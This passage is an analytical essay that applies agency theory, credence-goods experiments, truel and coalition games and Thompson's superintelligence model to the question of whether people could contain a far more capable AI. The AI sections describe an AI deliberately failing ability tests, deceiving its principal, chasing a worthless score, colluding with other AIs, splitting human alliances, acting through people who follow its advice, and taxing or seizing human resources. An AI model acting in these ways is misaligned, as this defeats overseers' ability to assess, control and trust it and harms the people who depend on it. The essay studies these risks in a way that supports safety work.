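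New Jersey casinos then found other ways to deal with counters. Court papers in the Third Circuit's *Doug Grant, Inc. v. Greate Bay Casino Corporation* (2000) describe several that the commission allowed. For example, dealers could reshuffle whenever they liked, and a casino could limit counters to one bet at a time while letting other customers make several. The players who brought the case claimed that reshuffling at the right moments gave the casinos an extra 2% advantage.

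These methods cost the casino money because nobody bets while the dealer shuffles. In the Uston case, the casino accepted that different rules could almost eliminate the counters' advantage, but those rules would also have slowed the game and reduced profits. The casino preferred to remove the counters because that was cheaper.

### Traders who stay anonymous

Like bookmakers, financial dealers can treat customers differently when they know who they are. In the United States, large trading firms pay brokers to send them orders from retail investors, who seldom know anything the firms don't. A currency dealer can offer worse prices to a client who tends to buy just before the price rises, or stop quoting prices to that client.

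But some dealers want well-informed clients. In *Information Chasing versus Adverse Selection* (2022), Gabor Pinter, Chaojun Wang and Junyuan Zou argue that a dealer can learn from an informed client's order which way the price is likely to move, and use this in later trades with other people. They found that better-informed traders sometimes got better prices than less informed ones. A dealer may therefore accept a small loss on a trade with an informed client to find out what the client thinks.

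Traders on an anonymous exchange can't identify a more skilled trader and shut them out. Renaissance Technologies, an investment firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, has profited from this anonymity. In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), Gregory Zuckerman reports that its Medallion fund returned about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, and 39% after fees. Medallion makes huge numbers of trades, most with a very small edge. Robert Mercer, who helped run the firm, reportedly said that it was right on 50.75% of its trades. Somebody who sells a few hundred shares to Medallion loses almost nothing on average and never learns who bought them.

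Renaissance's results were famous for decades, and it still found people to trade with. The main limit on its Medallion fund has been that larger trades would move prices against it. The fund stopped growing and eventually turned away its outside investors, returning their money. Banks that knew who Renaissance was were also happy to lend to it and carry out its trades, because they earned fees whether or not its bets paid off.

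### Negotiators known to be tough

A reputation for tough bargaining can hurt a negotiator even when nobody refuses to deal with them. In *Tough Guys Finish Last* (2002), Catherine Tinsley, Kathleen O'Connor and Brandon Sullivan had people negotiate over several issues where both sides could gain by trading concessions. Some participants were told beforehand that the other person had a reputation for distributive bargaining, which means trying to claim as much as possible for oneself. The people who had heard this were more guarded and shared less about what mattered to them. The supposedly tough negotiators got worse results than those without the reputation.

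Suppose a buyer cares mostly about the delivery date and a seller mostly about the price. Both can do well if each gives way on the point that matters less to them, but only if they reveal which point that is. A buyer who expects the seller to exploit this information will withhold it, and the two may then meet halfway on both points. This makes the surplus smaller, so even a seller who takes most of it may get less than a friendlier one would.

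The experiment gives no direct evidence that people avoid brilliant negotiators, because it concerned a reputation for certain tactics, not for intelligence, and the participants were assigned to negotiate with each other. But it suggests that Ungar's taunting might have hurt him even in a game where his opponents stood to gain something.

### Partners known to be AI

Researchers have run several experiments on how people treat a partner they know is an AI. The largest is *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), in which Fabian Dvorak, Regina Stumpf and colleagues had 3,552 people play simple two-player games for money. Sometimes ChatGPT made the decisions for the other player, who still received the money. People who knew this were less fair, less trusting and less cooperative. When people were unsure whether they faced a person or ChatGPT, their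 behavior didn't get worse. Many were also happy to let ChatGPT decide for them, especially if the other player wouldn't find out.

In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Jurgis Karpus and colleagues found that people expected an AI to be about as cooperative as a human partner, but were less willing to cooperate in return. They were taking advantage of a partner they expected to behave well. Fear of a superior opponent is not the obvious explanation, since exploiting an AI is an odd way to respond to thinking it is dangerous and clever.

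People can also change their minds as they learn how an AI partner behaves. Yaomin Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, ran three experiments with 975 people who repeatedly chose whom to play with. Some candidates were AI systems, which behaved more generously than the humans. When the AIs were labeled, people were less likely to choose them at first, but over time they learned that the AIs treated them better and came to choose them more often than the humans. Without labels this didn't happen, because people often credited humans with what the AIs had done.

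So a label can hurt an AI at first and then help it, depending on how it behaves. The experiments are less informative about very capable AIs, because the games were simple, gave a clever partner little room to do anything unexpected, and had small stakes. An AI that behaved well in a hundred such games might still be a dangerous partner in a large deal.

### When refusing makes sense

Whether capable people are shut out seems to depend mostly on whether their skill harms the other side. When Uston first played at the Resorts casino in November 1978, it let him, apparently because the rules then gave card counters little advantage. In January 1979 a new rule restricted reshuffling and greatly improved counters' odds, and the casino barred him later that month. His ability had changed little in those few weeks, but it had started to cost the casino money. Donovan's casino tolerated his counting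 while he bet no more than $25 a hand. Even after banning him from blackjack, it was willing to let him play its other games, where counting was no threat.

Hiring shows that people can also be excluded when both sides would gain from including them. The managers feared that a brilliant accountant would leave, and evidence of commitment was enough to reverse their preference. A bookmaker's fear is harder to calm, because a skilled bettor who promises to stay for years would still take the bookmaker's money.

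To exclude someone, people also have to recognize them. The players in the New Jersey case complained that agencies kept files with photographs of suspected card counters and shared them among casinos. Bettors sometimes open several accounts, which Rhodes worries could undermine controls meant to prevent crime. A reputation can also outlast the behavior that earned it. Over six months in Massachusetts, most customers' limits stayed the same even when their betting had become much better or worse.

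Finally, it is easier to refuse a very capable person when someone else will do nearly as well. New London had hundreds of other applicants, and a casino has plenty of customers who can't count cards. A company that badly needs a rare skill can't refuse as easily. Galperin advises startups and charities to reconsider overqualified applicants, because they may be able to hire someone exceptional for a fraction of the usual cost. If one employer rejects such a person, a competitor can benefit by hiring them, so it is hard for employers as a group to keep very capable people out. Casinos have no such reason to accept a card counter whom a competitor has turned away, so they are likely to turn him away too.

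## Are people worse off when they employ someone much smarter than themselves?

The hiring managers in Galperin's experiments feared that a brilliant candidate would leave. People who worry about advanced AI fear instead that a brilliant agent will take advantage of an employer who can't follow what it is doing. For decades, economists have studied how employers deal with agents who know more than they do, and in 2019 one of them, Robin Hanson, argued that this research gives little support to the fear about AI.

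### Hanson's reply to Christiano

Hanson was answering Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had described how people might gradually lose control to AI. Christiano wrote that machine learning is best at goals that are easy to measure over a short time. Trial and error can reveal how to get Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing Alice would help create the society Bob wants. As AI took over more of the work, companies and governments would get better at hitting their targets, but those targets would increasingly differ from what people cared about. A police force, for example, might reduce complaints by giving people a false sense of security. Some AI systems might also seek influence for themselves, until people could no longer regain control.

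In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Overcoming Bias, 2019), Hanson read this as a prediction of enormous agency rents and losses. He thought these usually grow in proportion to the value of the work. If a better agent doubles what a client gains, the agent's rent may double too, but the client is still better off. Christiano's argument seemed to require losses to outgrow gains by so much that people ended up far worse off, and Hanson knew of no support for that. Most economic models of agency already assume agents who are "perfectly rational and thus infinitely smart", and they typically predict modest rents.

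According to Hanson, economists have found that agency gets harder when:

- more of what agents know and do is hidden from the principal and from other agents;
- information about results is noisier, or results depend more on luck and less on effort;
- principals and agents are more impatient and more averse to risk;
- the agent is harder to replace;
- principals can threaten more extreme outcomes;
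- agents can coordinate more easily.

Intelligence isn't on the list. Hanson asks his readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing advisers. He suspects the child would be better off with more capable advisers.

### Where an agent's extra pay comes from

A small example shows why even perfectly rational agents earn limited rents in these models. It adapts the gold mine example from *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026), with a different cost of effort. A miner finds either $2,000 or $500 worth of gold. His chance of finding the larger amount is two-thirds if he works hard and one-third if he slacks. Hard work costs him the equivalent of $100, and he has no other job available. The owner can see how much gold he finds but not how hard he works, and she can't fine him.

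If she could see his effort, she would pay him $100 for working hard and keep $1,400 on average. Since she can't, she offers him a bonus b for a large find. He works hard if

(2/3)b − 100 ≥ (1/3)b, which gives b ≥ 300.

A $300 bonus costs her $200 on average. Half of that covers the miner's effort, and the other $100 is his agency rent. She keeps $1,300, still more than the $1,000 she would get by offering no bonus and letting him slack.

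The miner already reasons perfectly, so being cleverer wouldn't earn him any more. He earns a rent because his effort is hidden and he has no money to lose. If he could pay $100 in advance for the job, the rent would disappear. An inspector who caught slacking half the time and canceled the bonus would cut the rent to about $33. A miner clever enough to fool the inspector would bring his rent back up to $100, but no higher.

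Greater skill at mining helps the owner. Suppose a more skilled miner finds the larger amount 90% of the time when he works hard and one third of the time when he slacks. A bonus of about $176 is enough to get him to work hard, his rent falls to $59, and she keeps about $1,691. If he is so good that he succeeds 80% of the time even when slacking, she does best to offer no bonus and let him slack, which leaves her with $1,700.

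The result changes if the miner can do something the owner hasn't thought of. For $20, he can scatter gold dust in a poor seam to make it look rich, an old fraud known as salting. He then gets the $300 bonus without working hard and clears at least $280, compared with $100 for honest work. The owner has unknowingly offered him a reward for deceiving her. If she then spends $50,000 on a shaft, she will lose far more than he earns.

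### Options the employer can't foresee

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson focused on this kind of ignorance when they examined Hanson's argument in 2020. Nearly all agency models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, even if she can't see which one the agent takes. This assumption rules out surprises, so the models can't show that nasty ones are rare. The economist Daniel Garrett gave Carlier and Davidson an example in which someone rewards an agent for reducing carbon dioxide, believing that the only way to do so is to capture and store the gas. If a chemical reaction would also reduce carbon dioxide but indirectly kill everyone, the agent could earn the reward by causing that reaction.

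Carlier and Davidson searched for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, asked several specialists in contract theory, and found two. When economists study such a gap, the weaker reasoner is usually the agent, such as a person who makes mistakes in dealing with a sophisticated company. So Hanson was right that the literature doesn't show smarter agents to be worse, but economists have hardly studied cases where the agent is smarter than the principal.

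They weren't hopeful about building better models of the unaware principal either. A model's result follows almost directly from the options the modeler gives the agent, and nobody knows what options a superintelligence would have. One reply is that ordinary employers are often unaware of things too, and economists would have had good reason to model this ignorance if it caused a large share of real agency problems. This is reasonable for ordinary jobs, but an AI might think of many more things that its employer can't.

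Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano whether he expected enormous rents, and he said he didn't. He thought that AI systems might earn ordinary rents and that people might even get richer in absolute terms. But the AI systems would get richer too, so people would have a smaller share of influence over the future and could lose badly in a conflict with them. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off as long as there is no conflict. Similarly, an employee who earns only ordinary rents could save up his wages, buy a gun and shoot his employer. Hanson can therefore be right about the size of rents without answering Christiano's main worry.

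Agency models can still help to estimate how much AI agents might earn. Rents tend to be larger when a task is complex and hard to monitor, and smaller when agents compete for the work. Copying an AI is much easier than training another human expert, so competition might keep an AI's rents low. But copies of one AI might also coordinate easily, and Hanson lists coordination between agents among the things that make agency harder.

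Most of these models also assume that a court will enforce the contract. Carlier and Davidson thought that if AI systems could break contracts freely, people would quickly realize this and stop using them. Their prediction is close to the exclusion claim, and it depends on people noticing while they can still stop.

### Child rulers and their advisers

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, countered Hanson's twelve-year-old ruler with real cases. Edward V of England was twelve in 1483, when his uncle and protector, who had little to fear from a court, took the throne as Richard III and probably had him killed. The chief administrator of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, deposed its ten-year-old king, Athitayawong, after 36 days. The Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest. Armstrong argues that economists mostly study places where strong institutions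 punish an agent who goes too far.

Examples chosen because advisers deposed the ruler are little evidence of how often this happens. Henry III of England became king at nine, during a civil war, and his regent William Marshal won it for him. Adult rulers also lose their thrones to ministers and generals, as Armstrong pointed out, and Guangxu was 27 when Cixi confined him. A fair test would compare how often advisers depose child and adult rulers. Even if children were deposed more often, the cause might be that they have fewer loyal soldiers, not that their advisers are so much wiser than they are.

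### Recent models of abler agents

Since Carlier and Davidson's search, economists and computer scientists have published several models of agents who know or can do more than their principals realize. *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (Deng and Li, 2026) models an agent who hides some of his abilities from a client who suspects nothing. Suppose a developer can write software worth $10,000 to a client at a cost of $2,000, but leads her to believe that it costs him almost $10,000. She pays him that much, and he keeps nearly all of the $8,000 surplus. If she can check his costs, he can't invent them, but he can still choose which working methods to reveal. Deng and Li prove that he can always secure at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the largest possible surplus by choosing what to reveal.

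The client's share can become arbitrarily small, but she never does worse than if she had hired nobody, because she can check what the developer delivers. The mine owner lacked this protection because she couldn't tell real finds from salted ones.

Agents may also have no reason to correct a client's ignorance. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) considers a client who can't conceive of everything that affects an agent's costs, as often happens with new or made-to-order projects. If she overlooks only possibilities in which the work is cheaper, no agent tells her about them.

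Testing the agent first might help. Only a capable AI can pass a test of ability, but it can also fail on purpose. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study what a designer can achieve by testing an AI before deciding what to let it do. If more capable AIs have aims closer to the designer's, she does as well as if she already knew each one's abilities and aims. A capable AI then has no reason to hide its ability, because showing it brings more freedom. If more capable AIs have aims further from hers, they hide their ability because showing it would bring tighter limits. Testing is then useless, and the best she can do is set the same limits for all of them.

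Bergemann and colleagues also show that a weak monitor could in principle control a much stronger agent. The monitor doesn't know what the agent should do, but it can see how the agent's aims differ from what people want. It chooses the agent's rewards from a menu the designer has prepared. With the right menu, the agent does exactly what people want, even if the monitor has a bias of its own. But this works only if the monitor can see the agent's aims, perhaps by reading its written reasoning.

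Consulting several agents can keep a person from being misled, but it can also backfire. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models superintelligent agents who know the answer to a question that a person can't answer. A single agent that wants the person to be wrong can always mislead them. In a group, each agent mainly wants the person to choose the answer it gave. Suppose there are two possible answers, the true one is slightly easier to argue for, and the agents slightly prefer the person to be wrong. Then the agents will all tell the truth if there is an even number of them, and all lie if there is an odd number.

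This happens because an even group can split equally, and the truth wins a tie. A lie wins only with a clear majority, which no agent can count on the others to provide. Ties are impossible in an odd group, so the truth loses this advantage and the agents' slight ill will determines the outcome. The pattern reverses if the truth is harder to argue for and the agents are slightly well-meaning. To choose a safe number of advisers, the person would need to know things about them that are hard to find out.

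### When customers can't judge the work

People already hire experts whose work they can't judge. A driver whose mechanic recommends new brakes may not know whether the car needed them, or even whether the mechanic fitted them. Economists call such services credence goods.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, had 936 students play customers and sellers over 16 rounds. Each customer had a problem that was equally likely to be minor or major, and only the seller could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and fixed only minor problems. An expensive one cost 6 points and fixed both kinds. A customer gained 10 points if the problem was fixed, and each player got 1.6 points if they didn't trade.

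If everyone cared only about money, nobody would trade without safeguards. The seller would always give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. The customer would gain 10 only half the time, so with prices in whole numbers she would pay at most 3. That would leave the seller with a profit of 1, less than he could get by not trading.

The table shows what the students did. Each cheating rate is a share of the cases where the seller could have cheated in that way.

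| Safeguard | Customers who traded | Major problems left unfixed | Overcharging | Customers' average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 88% | 1.00 |
| Customers can recognize sellers | 63% | 56% | 62% | 0.75 |
| Customers can choose between sellers | 73% | 73% | 79% | 1.21 |
| Bill must match the treatment (verifiability) | 50% | 60% | impossible | 1.06 |
| Seller must fix the problem (liability) | 82% | impossible | 75% | 2.12 |
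| Liability, and customers can choose | 99% | impossible | 70% | 4.56 |

When sellers were not liable for fixing the problem, customers would have earned more by refusing to trade. Liability made trading worthwhile for customers, even though sellers still overcharged most of the time. Competition lowered prices but did not improve treatment, and it helped customers much more when sellers were liable.

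In theory, an accurate bill should have worked as well as liability, because a seller could have set prices that earned him the same profit on both treatments, and customers could then have trusted him to choose the right one. But about 95% of the price pairs made the cheap treatment more profitable. Still, even without safeguards, 27% of sellers gave the right treatment in every round.

These sellers had an advantage over their customers because they were better informed, not because they were smarter. The same was true of taxi drivers in Athens. For *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues sent passengers on the same routes posing as locals, as Greeks from elsewhere or as foreigners. *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) reports that, across the 348 rides, drivers overcharged about a fifth of the foreigners and about 5% of the other passengers. They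 also took passengers who didn't know the city on detours about twice as long as those for locals. Most drivers were honest, though, and the detours were usually modest. An earlier version of the study with 174 rides, also titled *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2011), found an average detour of one kilometer on a ride of about 13 kilometers.

Drivers also overcharged more often when passengers had less reason to care about the fare. In *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, a later taxi experiment, passengers who said their employer would reimburse them were about 13% more likely to pay too much.

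### Which safeguards need a capable checker

Liability protected customers best, and it doesn't require them to understand the expert's work. A driver can tell whether the car runs without knowing how to repair it. The laboratory rules enforced liability automatically, but outside the laboratory someone has to enforce it, as with the car guarantee. Liability is also less useful when the results take decades to appear or when the agent can fake them, as the miner did.

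Checking what the expert did requires more knowledge. An accurate bill for new brakes doesn't show whether the car needed them. Sometimes a tool can supply the missing knowledge, and Balafoutas suggests that taxi passengers check the route with a navigation app. He also suggests that patients mention a fictitious doctor in the family. That might work on a human doctor, but a far more capable agent would be more likely to see through the bluff. A client could have a second AI check the first, but would then need a reason to trust the second.

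Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will be enough for AI agents, which act very fast and make decisions that people can't interpret. Market prices may restrain agents somewhat even when their owners can't control them. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models AI agents that care partly about profit and partly about a score that is worthless to their owners, such as one earned by passing a test without doing the work behind it. When agents divert computing power to chasing the score, wages fall and the remaining useful work becomes more profitable, which makes further diversion less tempting. But diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt every company. That risk makes useful work less attractive to the agents without reducing the score's value to them, so the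 restraint weakens.

A client who can't check the work can still keep the stakes small, like the car buyer who pays monthly, but she then gives up opportunities that require larger stakes. If the mine owner had refused to spend more than $1,000 on the miner's word, she would also have had to pass up any rich seam that needed a deep shaft. With an AI, this kind of limit works only if the client can tell how much damage the AI could do with the access she gives it.

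## Could weaker parties keep a far more capable one out?

A client who limits an agent's access protects only herself. If the agent also endangers other people, they may have to work together to keep it out. They might succeed, because being the strongest can be a handicap when more than two parties are involved.

Lee (1999), in *Triple Duel*, describes a well-known puzzle about three men who fight with pistols. Smith always hits his target, Brown hits 80% of the time and Jones 50%. They draw lots for the firing order, then take turns, each aiming wherever he likes, until only one is alive.

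Smith and Brown fire at each other, since each would rather face Jones at the end. Jones's best move is to fire into the air until one of the other two is dead. If he killed Brown, Smith would kill him with the next shot. If he killed Smith, Brown would fire next, and Jones would survive only one time in nine. Waiting gives him the first shot at whoever is left.

Half the time, Smith fires before Brown and kills him. The other half, Brown fires first, but he misses 20% of the time and Smith then kills him. Smith therefore beats Brown with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Jones, shooting first, beats Smith half the time and Brown five times in nine. The chances of survival are:

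- Smith: 0.6 × 1/2 = 30%
- Brown: 0.4 × 4/9 = 17.8%
- Jones: 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 5/9 = 52.2%

Martin Gardner published this solution in Scientific American in 1958, and the University of Cambridge's *Teatime Teaser Answers* reprints it. In a duel where a coin toss decides who shoots first, Smith would beat Brown 60% of the time and Jones 75% of the time. But when all three fight, Jones, the worst shot, is the most likely to survive.

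The best shot can even be the least likely to win. Ferguson, in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, describes a version by Martin Shubik in which the players draw lots before every shot. Players with hit rates of 80%, 60% and 40% win about 30%, 33% and 37% of the time, because both weaker players fire at the strongest. Ferguson also finds that if the players chose their hit rates in turn, each knowing the earlier choices, the first would pick 50%, even though he could pick 100%. The second would pick 100%, and the third would pick slightly less than 50% and have the best chance of winning.

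The weaker players in these duels gang up on the strongest without having to agree to it, because each fires at whoever threatens him most. But this protects them only if they hit often enough. Suppose Smith still never misses, while Brown hits 20% of the time and Jones 10%. Brown and Jones now do best to fire at Smith whenever all three are alive, yet he survives about 77% of the time.

### Alliances in the laboratory

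Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff tested whether people would openly combine against the strongest player. In their 1957 experiment, three players raced tokens along a board. On each roll of the die, every player moved the number shown multiplied by a fixed weight, such as 4, 3 or 2, so the player with the largest weight would win unless the other two joined forces. Any two players could form an alliance, add their weights together and agree how to divide the prize of 100 points.

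The table gives the results Shelly reported in *A Test of a Stochastic Model of Coalition Formation Under Two Conditions* for three sets of weights, with 90 games for each.

| Weights | Two weakest allied | Strongest allied with another player | No alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2 | 64 | 25 | 1 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 59 | 29 | 2 |
| 4, 2, 1 | 8 | 22 | 60 |

With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the two weaker players shut out the strongest in about two-thirds of the games. One explanation is that people expect partners to divide the prize in proportion to their weights, which would make the two weaker players prefer each other. The player with 2 would get 40 points by joining the player with 3, but only 33 by joining the player with 4. The player with 3 would get 60 points by joining the player with 2, but only 43 by joining the player with 4.

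With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the strongest player beats the other two combined, and most groups formed no alliance. As in the duel, combining against the strongest player stops working once the gap is large enough.

Harold Kelley and A. J. Arrowood objected that the weights of 4, 3 and 2 hardly matter, because any two players can win together. They thought people shut out the strongest player because he looked more powerful than he was, and they found that people did this less when they had more information. Vinacke and colleagues later explained the true balance of power to some players and found no general shift, although those who understood the explanation best did form alliances more evenly. If Kelley and Arrowood were right, looking strong can hurt even someone who has no real advantage.

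### Foragers and would-be rulers

Hunter-gatherers have united against stronger members of their groups for much higher stakes. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues that humans lived more or less as political equals until about twelve thousand years ago. He thinks they had the same tendency to dominate one another as other apes, but that the weak formed large coalitions and dominated the strong. Since nobody can observe prehistoric politics, he relies on comparisons with apes and with hunter-gatherers that anthropologists have studied.

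According to *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies*, such groups use ridicule, shunning, exile and execution to deter people from trying to take over. P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* excerpts a 1993 article in which Boehm collected examples. The !Kung of southern Africa sometimes executed "extremely aggressive men". The Iliaura of Australia got rid of a quarrelsome man reputed to have strong magic by handing him over to another group's vengeance party. In South America, a Yaruro chief was killed for making his own deals with outsiders.

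These cases involved bullying or self-dealing, so they aren't evidence that foragers shut people out merely for being capable. But they show that a group can control a member whom nobody could safely confront alone. *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* summarizes Boehm's view that an alliance could safely kill even the most physically intimidating man. The strongest man in a band still has to sleep, and a few others with spears can overpower him. A group can't count on doing the same to an agent that can copy itself or foresee the attack.

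The method also has limits among people. Forager bands typically have 20 to 30 members, and chiefs and kings commonly reappear in societies of hundreds or thousands. Boehm notes that a whole community can readily kill a leader who has no bodyguards or loyal police. A dangerous person with even a few loyal supporters is much harder to remove. In societies where clans feud, a slain leader's clan may take revenge, so it is safest if his own relatives kill him.

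### Why refusing together is hard

Keeping someone out is a collective action problem when the person who deals with him gets the benefit and everyone shares the harm. Suppose that dealing brings one party a gain of g and does total harm of h, spread evenly over n parties including itself. It will deal if

g > h/n,

even if h is greater than g and the group as a whole loses.

For example, suppose that each of 100 companies can hire the same powerful AI. Hiring it earns a company $1 million but causes $5 million of harm, spread evenly across all 100, perhaps because the AI uses each job to gain influence over the whole industry. The company bears only $50,000 of that harm, so it comes out $950,000 ahead. But if all 100 hire the AI, each earns $1 million and suffers $5 million of harm, a net loss of $4 million. A company that alone refused would lose even more, $4.95 million, because it would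 still suffer harm from the other 99 hires and would earn nothing.

A law could stop this with a fine of $1 million if the authorities caught every offender. If they caught only half, the fine would have to be more than $1.9 million. If a more capable AI made both the gains and the harms ten times larger, the fines would have to be ten times larger too.

Casinos that bar card counters and bookmakers that limit skilled bettors don't have this problem, because they would have to pay the winnings themselves. The exclusion claim is therefore most plausible when those who deal with the capable party bear the loss and know it. But they may not know it, since people in Anthropic's trial market didn't notice when their AI models got them worse deals.

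Small groups have this problem too. In a band of 25, each person bears only 4% of the harm from a private deal. But people in a band soon find out who is dealing with whom, and can punish it with little effort. The Yaruro chief, for example, was killed for his deals. A company among thousands might hide its use of an AI for years.

### Dividing the alliance

The capable party can also try to prevent an alliance or break it up. The simplest way is to avoid looking dangerous. In Ferguson's duel, for instance, the first player does better with a 50% hit rate than with perfect aim. An AI could get the same benefit by deliberately failing some tests of its ability. It could also act through others. For example, a shop that turns away AI agents will still serve a customer who follows an AI's advice word for word.

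Another way is to offer some members of the alliance a better deal. In Vinacke and Arkoff's game, suppose the two weakest players are about to split the 100 points 60–40, with 40 going to the weakest. The strongest player can offer the weakest 50. If the other two agree on an even split, he can offer either of them 55 and keep 45. Whatever split two players choose, at least one of them gets 50 or less, so the third can always offer that player more. Agreements between two players were final in the experiment, but members of a real alliance may go on receiving offers for years.

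People may also join the strongest party because they expect it to win. In a 1966 experiment that Shelly describes, Jerome Chertkoff varied the chance that an alliance would succeed once formed, and was able to make the strongest player the most popular partner. De Young likewise found that people tended to look for the alliance with the most resources when the result was uncertain, and were more likely to choose weaker partners when an alliance was sure to win. If people are unsure whether they can contain a very capable AI, some may decide it is safer to side with it.

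Finally, the more capable party can make itself indispensable. In Thompson's zinc game, people punish a theft only if punishing it costs less than tolerating it. Suppose a theft would cost them $10 million and punishing it would cost $6 million. They would punish it, so the superintelligence buys the zinc instead. If hospitals and power companies came to depend on the superintelligence, and cutting it off would cost people another $8 million, punishment would cost $14 million. That is more than the theft would cost them, so the superintelligence could steal the zinc and go unpunished.

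### An AI that nobody can punish

Thompson's model has three more cases, in which people are too weak to punish the superintelligence at all. In one of them, equally powerful rivals control other areas, and people can move some of their production there. The superintelligence can seize everything now, for a payoff of S, and receive only s in each later year because people have left. Or it can skim an amount T every year, leaving them just enough that they stay. Let δ be the value it places today on a payoff of 1 next year. It will skim if

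T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the superintelligence skims as long as δ is at least two-thirds. People avoid ruin, but it never pays them, because skimming is more profitable than buying.

This protection depends on the rivals competing. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two superintelligences could cooperate without trusting each other by supervising the building of a third that both trust and gradually handing power to it. People who fled from one to the other would then gain nothing. Thompson accepts that superintelligences might collude and leave people with nowhere to go.

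Thompson covers that possibility in his next case, where people are trapped under a single superintelligence. The same inequality determines whether it taxes them moderately or takes everything, but s is now low because ruined people produce little. The superintelligence might bind itself to a fixed tax so that people produce more. Thompson thinks the same reasoning would restrain a superintelligence that enslaved people, since cruelty that made them less productive would leave it with less output.

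He expects a superintelligence to be patient because it could back itself up and would have no natural lifespan. But a system that could live for a very long time might not expect to stay in control. If it thought a rival would overthrow it next month, it would have good reason to take everything now.

In the last case, the superintelligence gets only one chance to take anything. People decide beforehand whether to produce a surplus, and because it would steal any surplus, they produce only enough to live on. The superintelligence can then ignore them, for a payoff of I, or pay in advance for zinc that is worth E on delivery. If it values a later payoff of 1 at β today, it pays when βE ≥ I. With E at 30 and I at 20, β again has to be at least two-thirds.

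Thompson says that people's welfare gets worse from case to case, but his payoffs don't fit this. People get the highest payoff in the model in the last case, where the superintelligence pays them in advance, and they take a loss when it taxes them. This is because Thompson gives people no choices under the tax but lets them decide how much to produce when they are paid. If the superintelligence could force them to work, it wouldn't need to pay them.

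### Would people still be worth trading with?

Thompson's model also assumes that a superintelligence would want what people produce, which he defends using comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour it could make 100 kilograms of zinc or do $1,000 worth of engineering, while a person could make only one kilogram of zinc. The superintelligence gives up $10 worth of engineering for each kilogram it makes, so it does better to buy zinc from people at $5 a kilogram, even though it can make zinc a hundred times faster.

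This argument compares two uses of the superintelligence's time, but leaves out Yudkowsky's point that taking people's land or sunlight might pay better than trading with them. The effect is easy to see in the tax case. Replace s with r, the amount it would earn each year by running machines on everything that people now use. With S at 100 and T at 40, as before, it goes on taxing them under these conditions:

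- If r is 10, δ must be at least 67%.
- If r is 30, δ must be at least 86%.
- If r is 40 or more, no amount of patience is enough.

Once the machines earn as much as the tax brings in, taking everything is better both now and later. A far more capable agent would probably also build better machines, so r could rise with its capability while the tax it can collect from people stays about the same.

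Thompson briefly considers a superintelligence that needs nothing from people. He says it would have little reason to steal from them, though it might harm them as a side effect, such as by polluting. People might then pay it to do less damage, but they may have nothing to pay with if it has no use for anything they make. It might still want the land and energy they use, and people who couldn't punish it would have no way to refuse.

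Thompson's model therefore gives some hope while a very capable AI still needs human work, but much less once AI systems can run mines, factories and power plants by themselves.

### Restrictions on AI systems in 2025 and 2026

No AI system today is in the position of Thompson's superintelligence, and people can still switch AI systems off or refuse to use them. Governments and companies restricted AI systems in 2025 and 2026, but mostly for reasons other than fear of being outbargained.

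The most forceful example came from the United States government. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the Lawfare analysis concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

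Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries, so the legal basis for the withdrawal was national security. No customer had complained that the models bargained too hard. The episode also shows how a government can solve the problem of the hundred companies. A single order to the developer removed the models for everyone, so customers didn't have to decide one by one to give them up. This worked because Anthropic ran the models itself and had to obey American law.

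A developer can also hold back its own systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend). The concern about alignment is closer to the exclusion claim because it is about what the system itself might do, rather than what people might do with it.

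One company's restraint has a limited effect when others continue. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

Some websites also block AI systems. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, began blocking AI crawlers (programs that collect web pages for AI companies) by default on new customers' sites. Publishers had complained that AI companies used their work without paying for it or sending them readers.

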